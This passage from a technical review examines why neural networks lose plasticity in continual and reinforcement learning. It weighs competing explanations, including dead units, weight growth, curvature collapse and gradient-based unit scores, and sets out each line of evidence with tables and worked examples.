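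Wider networks lost less plasticity but still lost some. The fully connected networks in this test had between 16 and 256 units per layer, and the largest convolutional networks filled the memory of a GPU. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found the same benefit from width, but a mixed effect from depth. Deeper networks, with up to 12 layers, did better when whole classes swapped labels and worse when every image got a random label. The benefit of width fits the capacity argument, but it also fits other explanations, such as that each weight in a wide network has to move less to change the output.

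### What a reversed correlation rules out

In their 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues assume that a real cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction in every setting. If the correlation changes sign between settings, they write, a quantity can be "ruled out as a causal factor".

That inference is too strong. When two things both harm learning and one limits the other, the correlation between one of them and learning can change sign even though its effect stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a network's score on new tasks is 100 minus the percentage of dead units minus twice an index of weight growth.

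| Setting | Dead units | Weight growth | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 10 | 70 |
| A | 30% | 10 | 50 |
| B | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30% | 10 | 50 |

Each additional percentage point of dead units lowers the score by one point in both settings. But in setting B, the network with more dead units scores higher, because its weights grew less.

Something like this happens in real networks. In the 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues trained several architectures for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images whose random labels kept changing. In networks without normalization layers, the weights grew quickly and then levelled off, because saturated units (units stuck on a flat part of their activation function) pass back no gradient to make the weights grow further. A network may therefore end up with moderate weights because most of its units are dead. They conclude that weight growth can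 cause loss of plasticity even though the two are not monotonically related, which in effect withdraws the earlier premise. The argument concerns weights, but it applies equally to dead units.

The reversed signs rule out the simpler claim that plasticity depends only on the share of inactive units and always falls as that share rises, since the sign would then have been the same in every setting.

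### Linearized units

A ReLU that is active on every input still passes gradient but has become linear. Lyle and colleagues call such units "zombie units". Units with other activation functions can also become linear, or nearly so. A smooth activation function is nearly straight over a short range, so a unit that uses one becomes almost linear if its preactivation barely varies. A leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative preactivations, can't die, but it becomes linear if its preactivation stays on the same side of zero.

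If every unit is linear, the whole network is linear too, however many layers it has. For a linear network with one output and no biases, the 2024 paper shows that the rank of the neural tangent kernel can't exceed the rank of the input data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a training step could change such a network's predictions on 1,200 images in at most 784 independent ways. Dead units can lower this limit further by cutting connections between layers.

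A unit can die when its preactivations drift down and become linearized when they drift up, so a count of dead units misses some of the effects of drift. It is less clear how much harm linearized units do. In one experiment, Lyle and colleagues normalized the preactivations and then moved the bend of every ReLU up or down by 1 from their centre. The units' slopes varied less from input to input, but performance didn't always suffer, and many of these networks still did better than unnormalized ones.

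### Growing weights

Growing weights make the loss steeper in some directions. They can also grow at different speeds in different layers, so that the same learning rate affects those layers very differently. In the 15-million-step runs, networks with normalization layers got steadily worse at new tasks as their weights grew.

*SingularClip* describes a further problem, caused by normalization. If a layer's outputs are normalized, multiplying all its weights by a positive constant doesn't change the network's predictions. But doubling the weights halves the gradient, and a step of a given size also changes the direction of larger weights less. The network therefore learns more slowly at the same learning rate.

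This account doesn't require dead units, and widespread unit death would stop the weights from growing. It may explain why L2 regularization helped in Dohare and colleagues' experiments although units kept dying. However, most of the evidence is correlational, and penalties on large weights have other effects.

### Large regression targets

There is stronger causal evidence for the effect of large targets. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and its discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future reward totals 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In the easy classification environment, a good agent's network must therefore output nearly 100 for every image and every action, with only about 1 separating right from wrong actions. The average target rises towards that level as the agent learns. Lyle and colleagues suspected that the high average caused the damage, and would do so even if the targets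 did not change.

To test this without reinforcement learning, they trained networks on fixed random targets for 10,000 images, after adding 0, 8, 16 or 32 to every target. They then trained the same networks on new random targets, either with the same offset or with none. In both cases, the larger the first offset, the worse the networks did on the new targets. Targets with a wide spread but an average of zero did not have this effect, so the high average was responsible.

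These networks learned features that shared one large component, nearly constant across images, and used it to produce a large average output, although raising the output unit's bias would have been enough. In networks without layer normalization, the largest singular value of the feature matrix was on the order of 10³ with no offset and 10⁸ with an offset of 100. All the other components, which the network needs to tell images apart, were tiny by comparison.

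In this account, units die late, if at all. When the new targets had an average of zero, some networks that had trained with large offsets removed the old constant by saturating their units, until only the output bias was left. In these networks, unit death was a by-product of an existing problem.

Lyle and colleagues now attribute the DQN agents' difficulties in these environments to the rising average of the targets. If they are right, the 2023 correlations came from a setting where something other than dead units caused most of the difficulties. Weak correlations are unsurprising there, and little can be inferred from them about Permuted MNIST, where the labels are ordinary classes and many units die.

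### A common sign in the gradients

Different kinds of damage may still leave a network in a similar state. Lyle and colleagues looked for a common sign in the empirical neural tangent kernel, the version of the kernel computed from an actual network. For a network f with one output, its entry for inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the prediction on x with respect to every weight. If r is the list of current errors, one small gradient step on the squared error reduces the loss by an amount roughly proportional to rᵀKr.

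Take two inputs and two possible kernels:

| Change needed in the two predictions | K = (1, 0; 0, 1) | K = (1, 1; 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both up by 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One up by 1, the other down by 1 | 2 | 0 |

The numbers are the values of rᵀKr. With the second kernel, the network quickly learns to raise both predictions together, but it can't raise one while lowering the other. This is harmless as long as the task only requires the predictions to move together, but a new task may require them to move in opposite directions.

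The 2024 paper compares kernels on batches of 64 inputs. In a network trained on targets with a large average, the kernel was close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-1 matrix, so a training step on any input changed all predictions in much the same way. A ReLU network with many dead units, trained on changing random labels, had a kernel made up of blocks. The inputs in each block probably relied on the same few surviving units. A leaky ReLU network trained on the same kind of task had a similar but milder pattern.

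On this account, unit death is one of several ways a network can end up with a poor kernel. But the comparison uses only a handful of example networks, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The paper's other evidence is that treating several problems together, with layer normalization and weight decay, preserved plasticity better than either remedy alone.

### Losing directions of curvature

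Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, wanted a single measure that would hold in every setting, and first looked for counterexamples to the existing ones. They trained networks to memorize labels for 1,280 MNIST images and shuffled the labels after every 200 passes. The networks differed only in their activation functions: ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, or the identity function, which makes the whole network linear. They counted it as loss of plasticity when the error at the end of each task rose from one task to the next.

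The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity and eventually did worse than the linear network. The tanh and linear networks kept their errors low.

| Proposed explanation | Counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Weight updates shrink | Leaky ReLU lost plasticity while its updates grew |
| Units go dormant | Leaky ReLU lost plasticity without the predicted rise in dormancy |
| Feature rank falls | The rank fell with tanh, but the error stayed low |
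| Weights grow | Weights kept growing in the linear network, but the error stayed low |

In a further test, they added a penalty that increased the feature rank of a leaky ReLU network. Both the rank and the error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

The leaky ReLU result shows that plasticity can disappear without dormant units, but dormant units may still be harmful in ReLU networks, where dormancy and error rose together. Expecting one explanation to cover every activation function assumes that plasticity loss has a single cause. If it has several, each will fail to explain the loss for some activation functions, even if it does real damage with others.

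Lewandowski and colleagues draw their own candidate from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. They measure the Hessian's rank, which they call effective rank, with nearly the same 99% count that Dohare and colleagues apply to features and call stable rank. They take this measurement at the start of a task, after the labels or inputs have changed but before the weights have.

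The full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks, so its rank is approximated from the dot products between the loss gradients of individual examples, a quantity closely related to the neural tangent kernel. In a network small enough to check exactly, the approximation was accurate during the first few tasks. It became somewhat less accurate later but still followed the trend in the exact rank.

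The Hessian's rank fell as plasticity declined on Permuted MNIST, random-label MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Continual ImageNet. When the small experiment ran for more tasks, the tanh network eventually lost plasticity too. Its Hessian rank fell, while its feature rank stayed constant. Extra width or depth only delayed the decline, and an 18-layer network with batch normalization also lost plasticity. A penalty that kept the overall distribution of weights close to its starting shape preserved both curvature and plasticity.

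Dead units clearly contribute to the loss of curvature, because each weight into or out of one is a direction without curvature. In a network with 2,000 units per layer, a dead unit in a middle layer accounts for 4,001 such directions, one for each of its 2,000 incoming weights, its 2,000 outgoing weights and its bias. But leaky ReLU networks also lost curvature, so the loss must have other causes too.

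Lewandowski and colleagues concede that they don't know what makes networks lose curvature. Curvature and the ability to learn could also decline together without one causing the other. In their 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues saw no obvious correlation between the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature, and the performance of agents on Atari games.

### Collapse of the Hessian

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that inactive units, low feature rank and growing weights are all aspects of one event, in which most of the Hessian's eigenvalues shrink towards zero. On Continual ImageNet, a network trained in the ordinary way had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, most were close to zero, with only a few outliers.

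Their theory explains why this would stop learning when each task allows a limited number of steps. They analyse a network with one hidden layer of M units. The output weights are fixed, and so is the set of inputs that switches each unit on. Only the incoming weights can learn. If the network has a single output, its neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (1/M) × Σₕ aₕ² gₕ(x) gₕ(x′)

where aₕ is the output weight of unit h, and gₕ(x) is 1 if the unit is on for input x and 0 if it is off. A dead unit has gₕ = 0 for every input, so it adds nothing to the kernel. A unit that is always on adds only a multiple of x · x′, which is what a linear model would have. The formula therefore covers both dead and linearized units.

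With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, the part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ is multiplied by 1 − ημ at each step. Suppose η is 0.1 and a task lasts 1,000 steps. About 0.004% of that part of the error remains at the end if μ is 0.1, compared with 99% if μ is 0.0001. How much a network can learn during a task therefore depends on how much of its error lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

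Prakash and colleagues prove that this kernel, once weighted by the loss, has essentially the same spectrum as a standard approximation to the Hessian, so the kernel and curvature accounts largely describe the same thing. They also prove that, for Permuted MNIST, reordering the pixels does not change the theoretical kernel of a new network. Each permutation is therefore equally easy for a new network to learn, so the growing difficulty must come from how earlier training changed the weights.

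The theory can't explain how units die, because it holds their on/off patterns fixed, but it does describe the harm their death causes. As a remedy, Prakash and colleagues combine a penalty on large weights with one that keeps feature rank high, and this combination matched or beat existing methods on several benchmarks. They also found that existing remedies for apparently different problems all prevent the collapse. This would be expected whether the collapse is the common cause of lost plasticity or a common symptom of it.

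### Lopsided weight matrices

*SingularClip* locates another problem in the weight matrices. Each layer's weight matrix multiplies the error signal as it travels backwards, and the matrix's singular values determine how much each component of the signal grows or shrinks. If the singular values are 10 and 0.01, a signal with two components of size 1 comes out with components of 10 and 0.01. Earlier layers then hardly receive the second component.

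During training on random-label CIFAR-10, the ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its smallest grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. This isn't necessarily a problem while the task stays the same, because the directions with large singular values tend to line up with the gradients that produced them. When the task changes, the new error signals may pass through the directions with small singular values instead.

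One experiment tested the effect in untrained networks. The experimenters gave them weight matrices with d singular values of 1 and the rest around 0.00001, then rescaled the matrices so that their overall size was the same for every d. Networks with a smaller d needed more steps to fit a set of MNIST images. This shows that lopsided weights can slow learning by themselves, though few trained networks are likely to be as lopsided as the extreme cases.

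The accompanying theorem is about two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLUs and so no dead units. It gives a minimum learning time that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between singular values. This guarantees only a mild slowdown, since raising the ratio from a thousand to a million about doubles the minimum.

The proposed remedy periodically clips all singular values of the weight matrices to a fixed range, such as 0.5 to 2. It kept online accuracy higher than six alternatives did on five sequences of image tasks. One alternative limited only the largest singular value, which suggests that the small ones matter too. But clipping changes the incoming weights of every unit, so it may also revive some dead ones. Dormant units are still a separate mechanism in this account, and they can't be identified from the weight matrices alone, since a unit with large weights can still be dead.

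### Old optima as traps

Another explanation, from He (2026) in *Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that weights optimal for an old task can be a poor local optimum for the new one. Some weights stay trapped there, and the rest have to change more to compensate. If the outputs of trapped units interfere with the new task, the network learns to suppress them. Dormancy would then result from the trapping, and a network with many dormant units could still learn a sufficiently different task.

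The main experiment used PPO agents that had trained for 20 million steps to make a simulated robot run. The agent with ReLUs had many dormant units in its value network, which estimates future reward, while an agent without activation functions had few. Both value networks then learned an unrelated formula with 17 input variables from 1,000 random examples about as well as a randomly initialized network did.

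This is a counterexample to the idea that a high dormant fraction always means poor learning, but two other explanations remain possible. The formula may have been easy enough to learn with the remaining units. The change of inputs may also have revived some units, since a unit that is silent for every position of the robot can respond to random numbers. He also observed that the agent with ReLUs learned to run faster despite its dormant units. But removing the activation functions makes a network linear, so the agents differed in much more than dormancy.

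The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a unit is fully dormant exactly when its output has zero gradient with respect to its inputs. This equivalence can't show that missing gradients cause dormancy, because it holds in both directions. The idea that old optima trap networks also fits poorly with the learning curves from 2023, which became shallower instead of reaching the plateau that a local optimum would have produced. Old optima may still trap networks in other settings.

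### How well the rival measures predict learning

Measuring rank instead of counting units can also miss a loss of plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have nearly full feature and kernel rank and still learn nothing. In their regression example, the hidden layer separates all but two of the inputs perfectly, and every unit outputs zero on those two. The new task requires outputs of 1 and −1 on these two inputs and 0 on all the others, where the network already outputs 0. No weight gets any gradient, so the network never improves. A sufficiently wide fresh network would, with high probability, remove nearly all of the loss in one step.

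The example is artificial, but it shows a real limitation of these measures, which leave out the labels. High rank doesn't help if the new labels depend on the few distinctions the network can't make.

Wang and colleagues then saved networks at many points during continual training and measured how much one gradient step on a new task reduced each network's loss. For every pair of networks, they checked whether a given measure correctly predicted which network's loss would fall more. Guessing would be correct for half the pairs. Hessian rank was correct for 73% of pairs on a regression task with slowly changing inputs and 82% on Permuted MNIST. The effective rank of the features, which Lewandowski and colleagues had rejected as inconsistent, was correct for 70% and 86%.

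The fraction of active units correctly predicted which network would learn more in 67% of pairs on the regression task but only 35% on Permuted MNIST, where the networks with more active units usually learned less. The relationship between active units and learning again changed sign between settings, this time in small supervised networks. Over 100 steps, Hessian rank also became less reliable on Permuted MNIST, with its accuracy falling to 72%. The best predictor on both tasks used the size and consistency of the new task's gradients. For a single step, it picked the right network in 99% of pairs on the regression task and 91% on Permuted MNIST.

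## The case for measuring gradients instead of outputs

The best predictor in Wang and colleagues' comparison used gradients for the whole network, while other researchers use gradients to judge single units. These researchers agree that inactive units harm learning, but they think the size of a unit's output is a poor guide to whether it can still learn.

The chain rule gives some support for measuring gradients, because the size of a unit's output doesn't enter the gradient for its incoming weights. If two ReLUs have the same inputs, outgoing weights and error signals, one with a preactivation of 0.01 gets as much gradient as one with a preactivation of 10. Even a strongly active unit gets almost no gradient if its outgoing weights are tiny or the error signals coming back through them cancel out. A ReLU's output shows how much gradient it gets only when the unit is dead, in which case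 the gradient is zero. The disagreement is therefore about weakly active units and units with other activation functions.

### GraMa

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score called GraMa (Gradient Magnitude Neural Activity Metric). It has the same form as the dormancy score, with gradients in place of outputs:

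Gᵢ = (average gradient magnitude of unit i) / (mean of these averages across the layer)

A unit counts as inactive if Gᵢ is at or below a threshold τ.

The paper's formula takes the gradient with respect to the unit's output, ∂L/∂h, which can't be quite right. This gradient equals v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …, which can be large even for a dead unit. But the paper's proof that dead ReLUs score zero also multiplies by the activation derivative and the unit's inputs, which gives the gradient with respect to the incoming weights. The score works as intended if it measures that gradient.

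The proof covers only units whose output is exactly zero. With a threshold above zero, the two scores can pick different units, as in this layer of four:

| Unit | Average absolute output | Average gradient magnitude | Dormant at τ = 0.025 | Inactive by GraMa at τ = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.02 | 1.50 | yes | no |
| C | 1.00 | 2.48 | no | no |
| D | 2.98 | 0.02 | no | yes |

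Both columns average 1.00, so the entries are also the scores. Unit A is dead. Unit B has a small output but large outgoing weights, so a small change in its output changes the loss a lot. Unit D is the most active of the four, but its outgoing weights are close to zero. A method that resets dormant units would reset B while it is still learning, whereas one that uses GraMa would reset D.

A low GraMa score at one moment doesn't prove that a unit can't learn. The gradient of an outgoing weight is h × gₖ, and unit D's output h is large, so its outgoing weights can grow quickly. Its incoming weights will then get gradient again. A freshly reset unit also has a score of zero, because the reset sets its outgoing weights to zero, and the score stays there until those weights have moved.

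### Tests in larger agents

Liu and colleagues argue that outputs are less informative in more complicated networks. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the sum can be large even when the block's own units contribute nothing. Normalization layers rescale outputs, so the size of an output no longer reflects what its unit does. A leaky ReLU can have a small output and still pass gradient.

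*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* solves the last problem differently. It acknowledges GraMa but still counts inactive units by their outputs, with a separate rule for each activation function. A ReLU unit counts as inactive when its output is near 0, and a tanh unit when its output is near −1 or 1. This works when the slope can be inferred from the output, but it doesn't account for the outgoing weights or the error signals.

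To compare the scores, Liu and colleagues built ReGraMa, which follows ReDo's procedure but chooses units by their GraMa scores. Their main test used BRO-net, a residual network with layer normalization that learns to control simulated bodies. They checked the units every 1,000 steps, with a threshold of 0.01 for ReGraMa and 0.02 for ReDo. The table gives average scores over three runs, relative to an untreated agent, and includes continual backpropagation for comparison.

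| Task | ReGraMa | ReDo | Continual backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid Stand | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid Run | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Dog Stand | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Dog Walk | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

ReGraMa beat ReDo on all four tasks, and ReDo did worse than no treatment on three. ReGraMa's lead over continual backpropagation is clear only on Humanoid Run. ReGraMa also resets the parameters of the normalization layers, which Liu and colleagues say improved performance, so the choice of which units to reset may not explain its whole advantage over ReDo.

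They found a similar advantage in DACER, an agent that generates its actions with a diffusion model. When they replaced the ReLUs of a simpler agent with tanh or sigmoid units, ReDo sometimes did worse than no treatment. In that test they set ReGraMa's threshold to zero. Because the gradient of a tanh or sigmoid unit is seldom exactly zero, ReGraMa probably reset few units, and part of its lead over ReDo may come from leaving the network mostly unchanged. In a plain ReLU network learning a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes, the two methods improved accuracy by about the same amount.

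Liu and colleagues also removed units from a BRO-net agent during training. Performance on Dog Walk dropped less when they removed the units GraMa flagged than when they removed the units the dormancy score flagged. This is evidence that low-gradient units are safe to reset. It is weaker evidence that they can't learn, because a unit with tiny outgoing weights has a low gradient and also contributes little to the network's output.

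Their claim that units irreversibly lose the ability to learn is based on 1,000 units with scores of at most 0.0095 early in an untreated agent's training. None later rose above that threshold. But the scores are relative to the layer, so a unit's gradient could have grown without its score rising if its neighbours' gradients grew too. The test also used only one task, and changing the task might have revived some units.

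### Units that are silent in both directions

A more cautious rule is to reset a unit only if its output and gradient are both small. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such units silent. Their PPO agent chooses the picture quality of a video stream as bandwidth changes. A unit is silent if its dormancy score is at most 0.5 and the average gradient of its incoming weights is at most 0.05. This is the gradient of the network's summed outputs, not of the loss, and it isn't normalized within the layer.

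When bandwidth switched between high and low, agents that reset silent units had an average quality score of 0.504, compared with 0.406 for agents that reset units by output alone and 0.181 for untreated agents. Each method had two training runs.

On recorded bandwidth from real networks, the differences were much smaller:

| Units reset | Quality score | Dormant fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.876 | 16.9% |
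| Low output | 0.877 | 5.8% |
| Low gradient | 0.854 | 14.8% |
| Both low | 0.891 | 8.1% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.045, so the order could be due to chance. If the order is real, it counts against using gradients alone. He and Liu suggest that some low-gradient units still had useful outputs, which the resets destroyed. The table also gives little support for counting dormant units, since the method that left the fewest hardly improved the score.

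### The theorem about zero outputs

He and Liu also prove that a unit's dormancy score is zero if and only if the gradient of its output is zero on every input and the output itself is zero on at least one input. The second condition excludes units stuck at a nonzero constant, such as 5.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The unit's output is a continuously differentiable function of its inputs, meaning that its slope exists everywhere and never jumps.
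- The average absolute output of every unit is below some fixed bound.
- The average output of the layer stays above some positive number, so the score is never zero divided by zero.

The proof also works only if the inputs fill a connected region. Otherwise, a function with zero slope could have different constant values in separate regions.

ReLU doesn't meet the first assumption, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but the conclusion still holds. The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is φ′(z) × (w₁, w₂, …), with φ′(0) set to 0. If the output is always zero, z is never positive, so the gradient is always zero. Conversely, if the gradient is always zero, either z is never positive or all the weights are zero. If z is never positive, the output is always zero. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant, so if it is zero for one input, it is zero for all of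 them. This argument works even for a finite sample of inputs.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the gradient of a unit's output with respect to its inputs, whereas learning depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A tanh unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero meets both conditions, because its output is zero and doesn't change with the input. But the slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the unit's incoming weights still receive a gradient as long as its outgoing weights pass back an error signal. He and Liu take the theorem to show that dormant units receive no gradient in training, which is wrong for this unit.

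### Outputs and gradients in the same run

In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) measured outputs and gradients in the same training run. Three simulated drones provided emergency phone coverage while the users' movements and demands changed in phases. The drones shared a policy network, which chose their actions, and a value network, each with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs.

| Layer | Low output (score ≤ 0.5) | Low gradient (score ≤ 0.08) |
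| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy, first | about 45% | about 17% |
| Policy, second | about 30% | about 10% |
| Value, first | about 33% | about 18% |
| Value, second | about 62% | about 62% |

In the first policy layer, at least 28 of every 45 low-output units had gradients above the threshold. These units cannot have been dead on the data used to compute the gradients, so they were weakly active and the optimizer was still changing them.

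However, the size of the gap depends on the thresholds. The output threshold is 0.5 times the layer's average, while the gradient threshold is 0.08 times the average. Even if the two scores were distributed identically across a layer, more units would fall below the output threshold. The measurement shows that many units with below-average outputs still get gradient, but not that outputs are a worse measure than gradients at equally strict thresholds.

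The choice of threshold also affects the comparison of resets. Agents without resets had an average return of 58.1 as the phases changed. Resetting only units with both low output and low gradients raised it to 72.6, while resetting all low-output units lowered it to 39.4. But when Qiu and colleagues cut the output threshold from 0.5 to 0.05, the output-only method reached about 69, so most of the damage came from a threshold that allowed too many resets. The gradient check still helps in practice because it made the method much less sensitive to the threshold.

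When the task stayed the same, untreated agents did best, with a return of 83.4 against 78.4 for the combined rule.

### Gradients relative to weights

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, divide the size of a unit's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, average this ratio over time, and then divide by the layer's mean. They call a unit stagnant if the result is below 0.25. They account for weight size because a given step changes large weights proportionally less, so a unit can get a fair amount of gradient and still hardly change what it responds to. The measure therefore reflects both weak gradients and weight growth.

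The experiments used teams of agents trained with QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a mixing network combines these estimates into one for the team. Most stagnant units were in the mixing network. When the experimenters blocked the gradients of more units in that network, the team's value estimates became less accurate. This shows that a network learns less well when part of it can't learn, but it doesn't show that naturally stagnant units cause the same harm.

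Their most useful experiment swaps the criteria for choosing units between two treatments, ReDo and their own method, KNIFE. KNIFE freezes a copy of the chosen unit and adds a new trainable unit beside it. A second frozen unit cancels the new unit's initial output, so the network's predictions don't change at first. The table shows how often the teams won simulated StarCraft battles, both in an ordinary setting and with two alternating tasks.

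| Treatment and units chosen | Ordinary setting | Alternating tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| ReDo, dormant units | 50.3% | 81.2% |
| ReDo, stagnant units | 55.2% | 88.0% |
| KNIFE, dormant units | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| KNIFE, stagnant units | 60.9% | 91.2% |
| KNIFE, non-stagnant units | 46.1% | 77.5% |

Choosing stagnant instead of dormant units raised the win rate by about 4 to 7 percentage points, whichever treatment followed. This is better evidence for a gradient-based criterion than a comparison of two complete methods, because the treatment stays the same. The comparison is still imperfect because the criteria may select different numbers of units, and the full version of KNIFE also treats units with unusually large relative gradients. It also leaves out GraMa, so it can't show whether dividing by the weights improves on using the gradient alone.

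### Small gradients after successful learning

A small gradient may only mean that the network has already learned the task, because all the gradients, including those of healthy units, approach zero as the errors do.

Normalizing within a layer solves part of this problem. If all the gradients in the four-unit example shrink a thousandfold because the errors have shrunk, every GraMa score stays the same, and B and C don't look inactive. But the scores also stay the same if the gradients shrink because the layers above no longer pass back a useful signal, so GraMa can't detect that a whole layer has nearly stopped learning.

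Normalization also doesn't help when some units finish learning before others. Suppose one unit responds only to pictures of cats, which the network already classifies correctly, while the rest of its layer is still learning to recognize dogs. The cat unit gets a low score because the network has little left to learn about cats, and resetting it would destroy a useful feature. Resetting only units that also have a low output protects the cat unit if it is strongly active, but not if it responds only to rare inputs.

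In one case, successful learning can't explain the small gradients. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained two agents on five simple games in turn and then returned them to the first. The average gradient fell almost to zero, but the error in the agents' value estimates levelled off higher than it had the first time. The gradient was averaged over the whole network, so it doesn't show which stagnant units had finished learning.

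He and Liu instead use the gradient of the network's outputs, which doesn't automatically vanish when the errors do. Qiu and colleagues compared this with the gradient of the training loss, keeping the rest of their method the same. With the output gradient, returns in one run ranged from 34 to 81 depending on the threshold, and the best setting reached only 66 in a second run. With the loss gradient, average returns varied by less than 3 points between thresholds of 0.03 and 0.15.

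These results may be very noisy. The worst output-gradient run made only 4% as many resets as the standard method, so it should have scored about 58, much like an untreated agent, but it scored 34. Changing the interval between checks from 200 to 211 training steps lowered the standard method's return from 75 to 56. Qiu and colleagues attribute that drop to the timing of the checks relative to the phase changes, but they ran each version only twice.

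Under Adam, which Qiu and colleagues use, a unit with a low gradient score can still change its weights about as fast as its neighbours if its gradients are consistent. Large gradients aren't a reliable sign of health either. Klein and colleagues point out that gradients grow along with the weights, which can make training unstable, and Lewandowski and colleagues trained a leaky ReLU network that lost plasticity while its updates grew.

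A better test would measure each unit's gradient on the new task right after a switch, before the weights have adapted. The cat unit would again receive a nonzero gradient if the new task required it to change, but a unit that was dead on the new inputs would not. Wang and colleagues' predictor used the new task's gradients in this way, but not unit by unit.

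## The case that inactive units do little harm

A dead unit gets no gradient from the task, but that matters only if the network needs the unit. If a unit outputs zero on every input, deleting it and all its weights leaves the network's predictions on those inputs unchanged. If a network has more units than its task requires, most of its dead units may be unnecessary. Their accumulation may even be useful, because it shows which parts of the network to remove.

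If dead units reduce a network's accuracy, reviving them should improve it. Whitaker and Whitley (2023) revived units in networks that were learning to classify photographs, in *Synaptic Stripping*. After each pass through the training data, they found the units that were silent on a separate validation set and deleted the most negative 10% of each unit's incoming weights. With non-negative inputs, this raises the unit's preactivation. The table shows some of their fully connected networks after 50 passes, all with 1,024 units per hidden layer.

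| Images | Hidden layers | Dead units, untreated | Dead units, treated | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1,010 of 2,048 | 3 | 53.92% | 54.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2,610 of 4,096 | 53 | 55.04% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 6,052 of 8,192 | 248 | 54.08% | 54.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 5,454 of 8,192 | 78 | 20.58% | 21.84% |

On CIFAR-10, reviving thousands of units changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. In the deepest CIFAR-100 network, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Whitaker and Whitley regard dead units as lost capacity, and their method raised the share of hidden-layer parameters in use from 13% to 59% in the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. But that network became slightly less accurate, so it apparently did not need the extra capacity. The revived units may also have learned poorly because they kept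 most of the weights they had when they died.

### Why noisy training kills units

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, explain the accumulation of dead units by an asymmetry in the noise of training. The gradient from a small batch differs at random from the gradient over the whole dataset, so the weights of an active unit keep moving about even when there is little to learn. If these movements happen to silence the unit, the noise disappears along with the gradient, so nothing moves the unit back. (The title refers to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment about a demon that lets molecules through a door selectively.)

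Their simplest model replaces the unit with a single number that starts at w₀, above zero, and wanders at random. If it reaches zero, it stops for good. With a learning rate η, the probability that it is still moving at time t is

P(active) = erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If w₀ is 1, the probability is 68% when ηt reaches 1, 38% when it reaches 4 and 8% when it reaches 100. Every unit dies eventually, and it dies sooner if the learning rate is high or if it starts close to zero.

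Real units also receive a learning signal, which can keep them active, so the model fits best for units whose outputs have little to do with the task. This suggests that noise mostly kills the units that contribute least to the network's performance, which supports the case that dead units do little harm.

To test the role of noise, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST images using only the random part of the gradient, obtained by subtracting the full gradient from each batch's gradient. Units died even without a learning signal. Gaussian noise added to every weight left far fewer dead units, because it also moved the weights of dead units and revived some. When they restricted the Gaussian noise to live units, many more died.

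### Pruning through unit death

Pruning removes parts of a network to save computation. Most methods need a rule for choosing which parts to remove, but Dufort-Labbé and colleagues encourage units to die and then delete the dead ones. Their method, Demon Pruning, adds a penalty on the normalization layers' scale parameters, which multiply each normalized preactivation. Smaller scales keep preactivations close to zero, where a small change can silence a unit. The penalty rises and then falls during training, so the surviving units can recover. The method also adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights of live units. Every 1,000 steps, it deletes the units that are silent on a sample of training images (2,048 images in the ImageNet experiments).

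The table gives the results for a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet with Adam.

| Network | Units removed | Weights removed | Accuracy | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | none | none | 74.98% | 1.00 |
| Demon Pruning, weaker penalty | 61.8% | 80.1% | 71.52% | 0.81 |
| Demon Pruning, stronger penalty | 74.1% | 89.9% | 66.34% | 0.61 |

At similar levels of sparsity, the best competing method that removes whole units reached 68.67% and 64.20%. Demon Pruning did slightly better with SGD and momentum than with Adam, reaching 72.21% and 67.76%. The accuracy lost to pruning is harder to judge with SGD, because the paper lists the same 74.98% as before for the unpruned network, while other groups' unpruned networks of this design reached about 76.7%.

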